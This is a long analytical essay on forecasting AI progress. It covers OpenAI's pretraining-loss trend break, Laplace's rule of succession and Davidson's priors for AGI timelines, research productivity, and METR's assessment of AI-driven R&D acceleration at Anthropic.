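In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

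The slower line averages over an uneven history. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.09 over the four years to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08 of that. OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, then hardly at all, then quickly again, so the pace in 2026 is less unusual compared with 2022 than a factor of seven suggests.

Some of the flat stretch could also come from how OpenAI measured it. GPT-4o came with a new tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file is 900, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokeniser cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.00. An uncorrected change of this kind would have hidden progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain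 the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenisers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it's possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

Even if the break is real, it shows only that the rate changed. The later line covers less than a year and a handful of models, and METR's analysts chose the best-fitting breakpoint after seeing the data. The test material is all code, so a company that put more code into its training data could lower its score without improving as much on other text. The chart plots the models by date, but Raschka would like to see them plotted by training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or simply used more chips.

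The most optimistic explanation is that pretraining research has become faster, through better ideas or perhaps AI systems that help produce them. If so, the steep trend could continue.

gw offers a more ordinary one and thinks METR should have included it. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model it code-named Spud, finished around March 2026, was by the company's own description the product of two years of research arriving at once. On this account OpenAI repaired whatever had been going wrong, applied all the improvements that had piled up in the meantime, and then put to work the computing power it hadn't been able to use. If a company's supply of chips quadrupled every year while its pretraining runs stayed the same size, after two years it could make the next run 16 times as large. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it should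 be the default explanation until someone produces evidence against it.

The figures fit gw's account reasonably well. They fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to just under 0.8 in November 2026, an average of about 0.03 a year. OpenAI could have reached the same point by improving slowly and steadily, so the burst of 2026 may have been little more than delayed progress. If gw is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old ideas and spare chips. It hadn't obviously flattened by November, since Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its fit. But a two-year backlog could easily take more than nine months to work through.

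*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's pretraining loss. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect this difference if a large part of the break in OpenAI's trend was recovery from a problem of its own. Anthropic had less ground to make up, so its possible speed-up suggests that another cause contributed too.

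The comparison supports little more than that, because the two companies measured their models on different text, and some text is easier to predict. Source code full of standard phrases might give a loss of 0.8 where a collection of essays gave 2.0, so the levels don't show which company is ahead. The slopes aren't comparable either, because a fall of 0.1 may be easy to achieve on one set of text and very hard on another. Readers can still compare, with caution, whether and when each company's line bends.

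### Capability and pretraining out of step

Epoch's index kept rising in 2026, but METR found no break in it to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and none in an index of its own. If lower loss meant proportionally more capability, Epoch's index should have risen sharply. In early December, METR researchers suggested, in a note that Techkoll summarises, that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. The benchmarks let a model write at length, so an improvement in this skill can raise its scores even when pretraining has barely changed. OpenAI's models have relied on pretraining and this skill in different proportions over the years. The researchers' hypothesis would explain why capability jumped in 2024 without much progress in pretraining, and why pretraining jumped in 2026 without a matching jump in capability.

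This episode is better evidence for the argument from past success than the older objections are, because OpenAI's measurements confirm that the obstacle existed. It lasted about three years at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, whose staff had strong reasons to remove it. Conjecture's claim that no known obstacle would survive six months of effort was wrong in this case. Yet capabilities grew faster during those years than before, so someone who forecast a general stall in 2024 from OpenAI's loss figures would have been wrong, even though the figures were accurate.

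The timing of the workaround mattered, though. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion, so its researchers had been working on reinforcement learning well before the public started to worry about pretraining. If that work had taken two more years, OpenAI's best model at the end of 2025 might have been something like GPT-4.5, which is about 15 points below GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's top score would then have risen by about four points a year between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, compared with seven in the year before GPT-4. That would have been enough for a continuation forecast to come true, but too slow for a pace forecast.

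## How much a run of successes says about the next obstacle

Suppose, for illustration, that AI researchers have faced eight obstacles and overcome all of them. People who argue from past success have this kind of record in mind. The oldest method for predicting from such a record, an eighteenth-century formula, gives good odds of overcoming the next obstacle but much poorer odds of overcoming all of the next eight. It also rests on assumptions that AI obstacles don't meet.

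### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The answer can't be the share of past successes, 100%, because three sunrises would then make the fourth certain. To derive his rule for estimating the probability, Laplace assumed that each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability *p*. The rule also requires that the trials are independent and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in (Zabell 1989).

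The chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 successes in a row comes to 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the chance of *n* + 1 successes by the chance of *n* gives the probability of one more success for someone who has already seen *n*:

P(next one succeeds) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The same reasoning gives the probability that the next *m* trials all succeed:

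P(next *m* all succeed) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After eight successes, the chance of overcoming a ninth obstacle is 9/10, or 0.90. The chance of overcoming eight more is 9/17, or 0.53. That is higher than 0.9⁸, or 0.43, because each further success would raise the estimate of *p*.

The estimated probability of overcoming the next obstacle depends on how people divide up the record. If they merge the eight past obstacles into four, it falls to 0.83, and if they split them into 16, it rises to 0.94. The estimated probability of overcoming every obstacle on a future list as long as the past one hardly changes, and stays a little above one half however long the lists are.

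The Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan saw that Laplace's rule of succession gives little support to sweeping predictions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes his example, in which the odds after 100 successes are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 cases all succeeding. De Morgan thought that people are usually more confident than the rule because they know more than the bare count. He called the rule's figures minima, which other knowledge may raise.

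Other knowledge can also lower the odds of another success. *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* (Norton, 2024) applies the rule of succession to waking up in the morning. A 100-year-old woman has woken every morning, about 36,500 times, so the rule puts the chance that she won't wake tomorrow at about 1 in 36,500. American mortality tables put it at about 1 in 1,000. For a 20-year-old man, the rule gives about 1 in 7,300 and the tables about 1 in 300,000. The woman is therefore more likely than the man not to wake tomorrow, even though she has the longer record of waking.

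Norton argues that nobody may apply a rule like Laplace's unless facts about the case justify it. He describes one case where they do, in which someone draws a coin from an urn that holds coins of every possible bias in equal numbers, then tosses that coin repeatedly. To use the rule on AI, a forecaster needs some reason to think that each new obstacle is like another toss of the same coin.

### How AI obstacles differ from coin tosses

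Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose AI faces 16 obstacles and researchers can overcome only eight. If they took the obstacles in random order, the chance of starting with eight successes would be 1 in 12,870, so such a run would be strong evidence of general ability. If they went from the easiest to the hardest, they would be certain to start with eight successes and then fail eight times, so the same run would be almost no evidence of general ability.

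A defender of the argument can reply that researchers work on whatever is holding their systems back, often without knowing in advance how hard it will be to overcome. Their tools also improve, so they may now be able to overcome an obstacle that they couldn't five years ago. This reply works well for a new obstacle, but less well for one that researchers have worked on for years while overcoming others, since their failure to overcome it suggests that it is harder than the rest. Better tools help only if they improve as fast as the problems get harder, which is a question about research productivity.

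The list of obstacles may be biased, because people usually draw it up afterwards and remember the ones researchers overcame. Suppose critics named 20 obstacles and researchers overcame 12. After *s* successes in *n* trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the full list gives 13/22, or 0.59. Someone who remembers eight of the successes and none of the failures gets 9/10, or 0.90.

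In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) looked for technologies comparable to AGI and listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, after a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading of such successes suggested a 50% chance of reaching such a goal within 50 years. But the list left out fields that had failed, and when he tried to allow for them, he put the chance at 25% within 100 years.

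Defenders can fairly reply that critics wrote most of the objections on Amodei's list and presumably chose the ones they thought most serious. An obstacle that had halted the whole field could also hardly be missing from the list, because everyone would have noticed it. But these points support only the record of overall progress. People can easily forget to list an obstacle that blocks a single ability while AI improves at everything else. A forecaster who cares about that ability would do better to find a list published years ago and follow up every item on it.

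Another difficulty is that defenders can count every solved problem as a success and say that researchers haven't solved the rest *yet*, so nothing would ever count as a failure. With a deadline such as Conjecture's six months, OpenAI's trouble with pretraining does count as one.

Defenders may rightly object that counting a problem critics identified last year as a failure is just as unfair. Counting the time researchers have spent on every obstacle, solved or not, avoids this. Suppose they solved eight obstacles after an average of two years each, and four others have been open for an average of five years. The solved obstacles alone suggest one success for every two years of work, but all 12 give eight successes in 36 years, or one every four and a half years.

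Davidson cites an estimate of this kind from the research group AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. The estimate predates the AI proofs of 2026, so it is now a poor guide to how long conjectures will remain unsolved. When the methods for solving problems change, an old rate can turn out too high or too low.

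The trials may also not be independent. Norton points out that all sunrises have one cause, the earth's rotation. Only a cosmic catastrophe could stop it, and then every later sunrise would fail too. Growing compute may similarly be a shared cause of successes in AI. If it accounted for six of the eight successes, those six would be closer to one observation than to six. Counting them as one leaves three successes, and Laplace's rule would then give a probability of 0.80 that researchers overcome the next obstacle. Failures would also come together, because a halt in the growth of compute would leave several obstacles unsolved at once.

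But a shared cause can also make a prediction safer. People are far more certain of tomorrow's sunrise than Laplace's rule would justify, because they know what causes it. A forecaster who knows that companies have already bought the chips for their next two generations of models may be more than 90% sure that researchers will overcome an obstacle that yields to scale. This is a good argument, but its evidence is now the supply of chips and the effect of scale on that obstacle, and the number of past successes adds little.

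Defenders can also reject Laplace's starting point. Under his assumptions, the probability that *every* future trial will succeed is zero, however long the run of past successes. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed starting with a probability of one half that the successes follow a law without exceptions, and using Laplace's assumptions for the other half. As Wagenmakers and colleagues show, the law then has probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes, or 0.90 after eight. The chance of one more success rises to 0.99, and the chance of eight more to 0.95.

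These figures depend heavily on giving the law an initial probability of one half. Someone who started at 10% would reach 50% after eight successes and would put the chance of eight more at 0.76. Starting from 1%, the chance of eight more is 0.57, barely above Laplace's 0.53. Haldane's assumption suits a claim like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a statement about numbers can be true without exception. "Researchers overcome every obstacle" is a much less likely law, since some obstacles are limits of physics or mathematics. Defenders could restrict it to the obstacles between today's AI and human-level ability, where the human brain shows that no such limit applies. But "researchers overcome every one of these obstacles by 2030" would again need a low starting probability.

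### Problems of unknown difficulty

Laplace's rule doesn't account for how much work an obstacle will need. In a 2014 essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the chance of success when nobody knows how much work is needed. He meant it for problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligent machine.

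In Cotton-Barratt's model, each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total effort needed to solve it. Researchers get nothing until they reach that total. Effort can be money, researcher-years or anything else that adds up. Since nobody knows the scale of the problem, he spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the difficulty, so the difficulty is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 units as between 1,000 and 2,000.

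Suppose researchers have spent effort *x* without success, and the problem will take at most *b*. The difficulty then lies between *x* and *b*, a range of width ln(*b*/*x*) on the logarithmic scale. Raising the total effort to *kx* covers ln *k* of that width, so

P(success by effort *kx*) = ln *k* / ln(*b*/*x*)

for any *kx* up to *b*. If *b* is 10 times *x*, doubling the effort gives a 30% chance of success. If *b* is 1,000 times *x*, it gives only 10%.

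The ratio *b*/*x* depends on how well engineers understand the obstacle. Those who understand it can put a maximum on the work that remains, often not far above what they have already done, but without that understanding they have no good reason to rule out a very large effort, so *b* has to be large. For the AI system that got worse at research after a month, the developers' guesses of how long a fix would take ranged up to ten years. If they have worked on the fault for a month and treat ten years as the maximum, *b*/*x* is 120, and a second month at the same rate has a 14% chance of success. The chance is lower if even ten years might not be enough.

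Cotton-Barratt suggests, as a rough standard for deep uncertainty, that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing a problem's true difficulty. If a problem still meets this standard after researchers have spent *x* on it, *b*/*x* must be at least about 2,150, and doubling the effort has at most a 9% chance of solving it.

Even when the chance per doubling is low, researchers may overcome an obstacle soon if effort grows quickly. Suppose they have worked on a problem for five years and *b*/*x* is 1,000. If they continue at a constant rate, they will double the total effort over the next five years and have a 10% chance of success. If the total instead doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years and their chance is 50%. A defender who expects investment in AI to keep growing fast can therefore accept that an obstacle is poorly understood and still give researchers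 an even chance of overcoming it, though that estimate depends on money and staff as much as on researchers' record.

The model leaves out some things that people often know. Researchers may see that a solution isn't close, in which case the chance of finding it in the next small step is lower than the formula gives. They may also have a slow, resource-intensive method that is sure to work, and the resources it requires then set *b*. The formula also assumes that a solution exists, so anyone who thinks the problem may be impossible should lower the result. Cotton-Barratt admits that an even spread can't be exactly right, and offers it as a convenient approximation over the middle of the range.

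He also warns against judging progress by the number of parts solved, because one part of a problem may account for almost all the difficulty. If nine parts take one unit of work each and the tenth takes 1,000, a team that has finished the first nine has done less than 1% of the work. Likewise, if researchers have overcome eight AI obstacles and two remain, those two could require almost all the work.

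### Counting research effort as trials

Davidson applied Laplace's rule to a record of failure rather than success. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked how likely that person should have thought it, in 2021, that AGI would be built by 2036. His definition of AGI also required it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

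If each year counts as a trial, attempts to build AGI had failed 64 times by 2020. Laplace's rule gives a 65/81 chance that the next 16 trials also fail, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which implies a 91% chance that the founders of the field would have built AGI within ten years. The 91% also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, since it becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

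He therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability based on other ambitious projects. If that probability is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of his model the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

1/(*N* + *n*)

His central choice for *N* was 300. After 64 failures the annual chance falls from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. The record of failure makes little difference, because someone who expected the work to take centuries isn't surprised by 64 years without success. Under Laplace's assumptions, the same record cuts the annual chance from 1/2 to 1/66.

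Years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial. A year contains roughly four such trials at 4.3% annual growth, about the average for American research, and about ten at the 11% he estimated for AI. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% would get the same forecast as before, and AI's faster growth raised the estimate from 4% to 8%. In a third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run.

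The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns use first-trial probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 for a calendar year. The last column starts the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
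| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, into a central estimate of 8% and a range from 1% to 18%. He stressed that the inputs were highly subjective. The first-trial probability mattered most, and he thought his evidence for it was weak.

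The exercise is useful for showing how much the answer changes when the same history is counted differently. It is not a forecast for today, because Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, which is now the most important evidence. His cautious assumption about compute was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but by Amodei's figures the leading companies had already passed that scale by 2024.

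A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut first trial. Davidson answers that the trials are a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might take, and needn't be real. He also argues that his inputs matter more than the exact shape of the distribution.

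Davidson acknowledges that the shape of the distribution does matter when people can put an upper limit on the effort required. Suppose they are sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ calculations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, Davidson's method puts the chance of AGI by 10²³ calculations above 50%. Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over the logarithmic scale, which gives about 15%. Davidson recommends the even spread in such cases.

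His approach and the argument from past success use the same history. One forecaster counts eight obstacles overcome and no failures, while another counts 64 years without AGI. Both counts can be accurate, because overcoming another obstacle is a different event from completing the whole project. It is therefore a mistake to treat the 0.90 chance of overcoming a ninth obstacle as the chance of reaching AGI.

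### One route or every obstacle

A forecast that AI will keep improving can come true in many ways. Suppose better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and a new kind of network could each keep AI improving, and each has an independent 40% chance of working. Each will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. For AI to keep improving at its present speed, more than one may have to work. If at least two must work, the chance is 35%.

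A milestone forecast comes true only if researchers overcome every obstacle in time. With five obstacles and an independent 90% chance of overcoming each, the chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Having several possible remedies for each obstacle helps, but may not be enough. If each of the five has three possible remedies, each with an independent 40% chance of working, the chance of overcoming a given obstacle is 78%, and the chance of overcoming all five is only 30%.

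Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took this way of reasoning much further in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They defined their milestone as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and broke it into a series of necessary steps. They gave each step a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. The product of these probabilities was 0.4%.

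Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes the result very sensitive to the estimates. Ten steps at 60% each give a 0.6% chance of reaching the milestone, while ten at 80% give 11%. The method also underestimates the chance if AI can reach the milestone without one of the "necessary" steps, or if forecasters forget that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. But unlike a list of past successes, the method requires forecasters to name everything that has to go right.

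Shared causes raise the chance of overcoming all five obstacles but lower the chance that at least one of the three routes to further improvement works. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems will become very good at research. If they do, each obstacle has a 99% chance of being overcome, and if they don't, each has an 81% chance. The average chance for each obstacle is still 90%, but the chance of overcoming all five rises from 59% to 65%, because the successes tend to come together. Now suppose there is an even chance that companies can keep adding compute, and that each route has a 70% chance of working if they can and a 10% chance if they can't. The average chance for each route is still 40%, but the chance that at least one works falls from 78% to 62%.

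Davidson modelled AGI as a set of separate parts, all of them necessary. When he increased the number of parts from one to 100 but kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose, surprisingly, from about 4% to 7%. Early success is very unlikely when researchers must complete many parts, so more of the probability falls in later decades. He also assumed only that at least one part was unfinished in 2020, so the model allowed for just one remaining. If a forecaster knows that several independent parts remain, the chance can fall instead. A milestone forecast therefore requires some knowledge of which obstacles are left, which a count of those already overcome cannot provide.

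## Whether skill and resources keep pace with difficulty

A count of past successes also leaves out how much work each one took. That matters for premise 2, the claim that researchers' skill and resources are still adequate. If the problems are getting harder, equally talented researchers will need more resources, such as colleagues, money or chips.

### The hiding hand

In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of 11 projects, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ingenuity. The two mistakes tend to offset each other, so planners succeed at projects they would never have started if they had known what was coming. He called this the principle of the hiding hand, as if a hand hid the difficulties from people for their own good.

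One of Albert Hirschman's favourite examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli in Pakistan. Soon after it opened, the bamboo it was built to pulp flowered and died, so the managers found other supplies.

If the principle held for AI, a long list of poorly understood obstacles would be no reason for pessimism, because the people who wrote the list couldn't foresee the remedies either. But while Hirschman wrote that people "typically" take on tasks because the tasks look easier than they will turn out to be, he also wrote that people stuck with unexpected difficulties attack them "and sometimes even succeed" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle*, 2019).

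Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's principle on 2,062 large projects, mostly infrastructure, in 104 countries. They compared construction costs with estimates and first-year benefits with forecasts. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually have exceeded the forecast by more than costs exceeded the estimate. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost $100 million and carry 10,000 vehicles a day. If it costs $130 million and carries 14,000, it supports Hirschman, because the 40% gain in traffic is larger than the 30% cost overrun. If it carries only 11,000 at that cost, it counts against him.

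Flyvbjerg (2018) reports in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that about a fifth of the projects fitted Hirschman's pattern. The usual outcome was higher costs and lower benefits than planned. Even the paper mill later failed, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also point out that Hirschman's sample was too small to show what is typical.

*Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) called the test a straw man, in reply to an earlier paper that Flyvbjerg had written alone using the same 2,062 projects. Ika thought that comparing costs and benefits ignored the difficulties people had met and their ability to solve them, and that a fair test would cover a project's whole life. He asked World Bank supervisors to recall a project and rate it on a seven-point scale. Among the 161 projects they described, the hiding hand was four times as common as its opposite, in which planners are too optimistic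 about both costs and benefits.

Flyvbjerg replied that people remember their own projects too favorably and have reasons to make them look good. He also objected that Ika had counted four of the seven possible ratings as success, so random answers would have produced a success rate of 57%. The scoring alone can't explain Ika's result, since he found the pessimistic pattern in only 3% of projects, but the objection about memory is serious. Even on Ika's figures, ingenuity rescued only about 12% of projects from unexpected difficulties, four times the share that fit the pessimistic pattern.

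The larger study measured first-year benefits, so all 2,062 of its projects had been finished. Their builders had overcome the technical obstacles well enough to open, usually at a higher cost than planned. Abandoned projects couldn't appear in the sample, so the study can't show how often builders fail completely. Builders of roads and dams also rely mostly on known methods, while AI researchers often have to find new ones. If AI projects follow the same pattern, researchers may well overcome the next obstacle, but somebody will probably have to supply more money and effort than the researchers expect.

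### Research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how the cost of progress has changed in research itself. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they divided the rate of progress into two factors:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

Effort is the number of researchers, estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity is the amount of progress per researcher.

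Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate held roughly steady from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end, maintaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. The industry therefore had to increase its research effort by about 7% a year, doubling it roughly every ten years.

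A single field might run short of ideas while new fields open up, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole American economy. They found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

Suppose each generation of chips takes twice as much work as the one before, and 1,000 researchers complete the first generation in a year. If the industry keeps the same staff, the second generation takes two years, the third takes four and the fifth takes 16. If it doubles its staff each time, every generation takes one year, but the fifth requires 16,000 researchers. If the staff grows by half each time, the fifth generation takes a little over three years. Progress continues in all three cases, so a forecast that it will continue would be right each time, but a forecast that it will keep the same pace would be right only if the staff doubled.

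Moore's law can therefore support either side. People who expected engineers to run out of ideas in the 1970s were wrong for decades, but the engineers' skill was enough only because their number kept growing. Someone in 1971 who predicted four more decades of doubling from the engineers' talent alone would have been right, but would have missed the need for many more researchers. The industry could afford them because better chips attracted more buyers, so its past successes helped to pay for the next ones.

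AI companies have increased their resources much faster than chipmakers did. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over the past decade the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on computing hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplied together, these figures mean that effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, has grown about 11-fold a year.

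Researchers overcame the obstacles on Amodei's list during this exceptional growth. If companies stopped increasing their spending but the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. If capabilities rise with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would slow to about 62% of its previous pace. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers use much of the extra compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

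### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies can't hire ten times as many good AI researchers every year. If AI systems could do the research, effort might grow much faster than the supply of people allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether this had begun.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

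METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

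The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

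Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence could be read in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

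METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several specific ones. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding important, but notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's statement is better grounded than Conjecture's 2023 claim that no known obstacle would last six months, because METR had looked inside a leading company. But neither METR nor Conjecture could look for obstacles that will appear only after researchers have removed the present ones.

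### How much research AI would have to be doing

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice as much research work. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Suppose growing compute and better algorithms each normally account for half of a company's progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total pace requires algorithms to contribute one and a half times the old pace instead of half of it, so algorithmic progress must triple.

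Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI has caused.

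The extra labour must also keep increasing, for the reason Bloom and colleagues found in chips. A company that makes discoveries twice as fast uses up the easier ones twice as fast. Its human staff was growing only fast enough to maintain the old pace, so AI has to supply the rest of the increase. Cotra therefore thinks that after several months at the higher speed, AI may need to multiply the researchers' labour about tenfold. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate the current multiple at about 12.

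These estimates depend heavily on how much progress has accelerated. If the true factor is METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, algorithms have to supply 0.9 of the old pace instead of 0.5, and starting the acceleration takes only about 3.2 times the old amount of labour.

Faster programming alone would not be enough for a tenfold increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If programming used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, the same work takes 56% of the time, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. To reach a tenfold increase, AI would also have to speed up most of the researcher's other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Either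 AI is already doing that at Anthropic, or one of the assumptions behind the tenfold figure is wrong.

### Reinforcement learning as another explanation

nostalgebraist suspects that METR has measured the effect of reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. On this view each company sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

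This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so for OpenAI it already included most of the gains from the first reasoning models. A faster starting rate would make any later acceleration look smaller.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out either, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. But METR had access to data on compute for each kind of training, so it may have had good reasons to prefer another explanation. If so, those reasons are in the part that Anthropic removed.

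Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against a single change of speed. He grants that the public models might show just one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but that change is small compared with METR's confidence interval and could easily be noise.

Scores over the next year should be better evidence of what caused the acceleration. If reinforcement learning caused it, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new speed, or slow down once the easy gains are gone. If AI models doing research caused it, progress should speed up further as the models improve, unless the remaining problems get harder just as quickly.

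Even if nostalgebraist is right, the argument from past success gets some support. Reinforcement learning would then be a case where research productivity rose because researchers opened a new line of work with many easy discoveries left in it. But it would not be evidence that AI can supply the effort for the next invention.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement in AI makes the next one easier. Whether this feedback loop leads to ever faster progress depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages and explains how METR's findings changed his view of each.

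In the first stage, more capable models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because the labour seems to have increased a great deal while capabilities rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

In the second stage, more labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments. Some economists think that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. In the first version of the post, on 12 November, Davidson argued that METR's findings ruled out strong versions of this view because progress had already doubled in speed without faster growth in compute. Six days later he wrote more cautiously that the findings counted against the most extreme version. Compute might still cap progress at several times today's speed, and some algorithms may be discoverable only with much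 larger training runs. He now considers this stage only slightly stronger than before.

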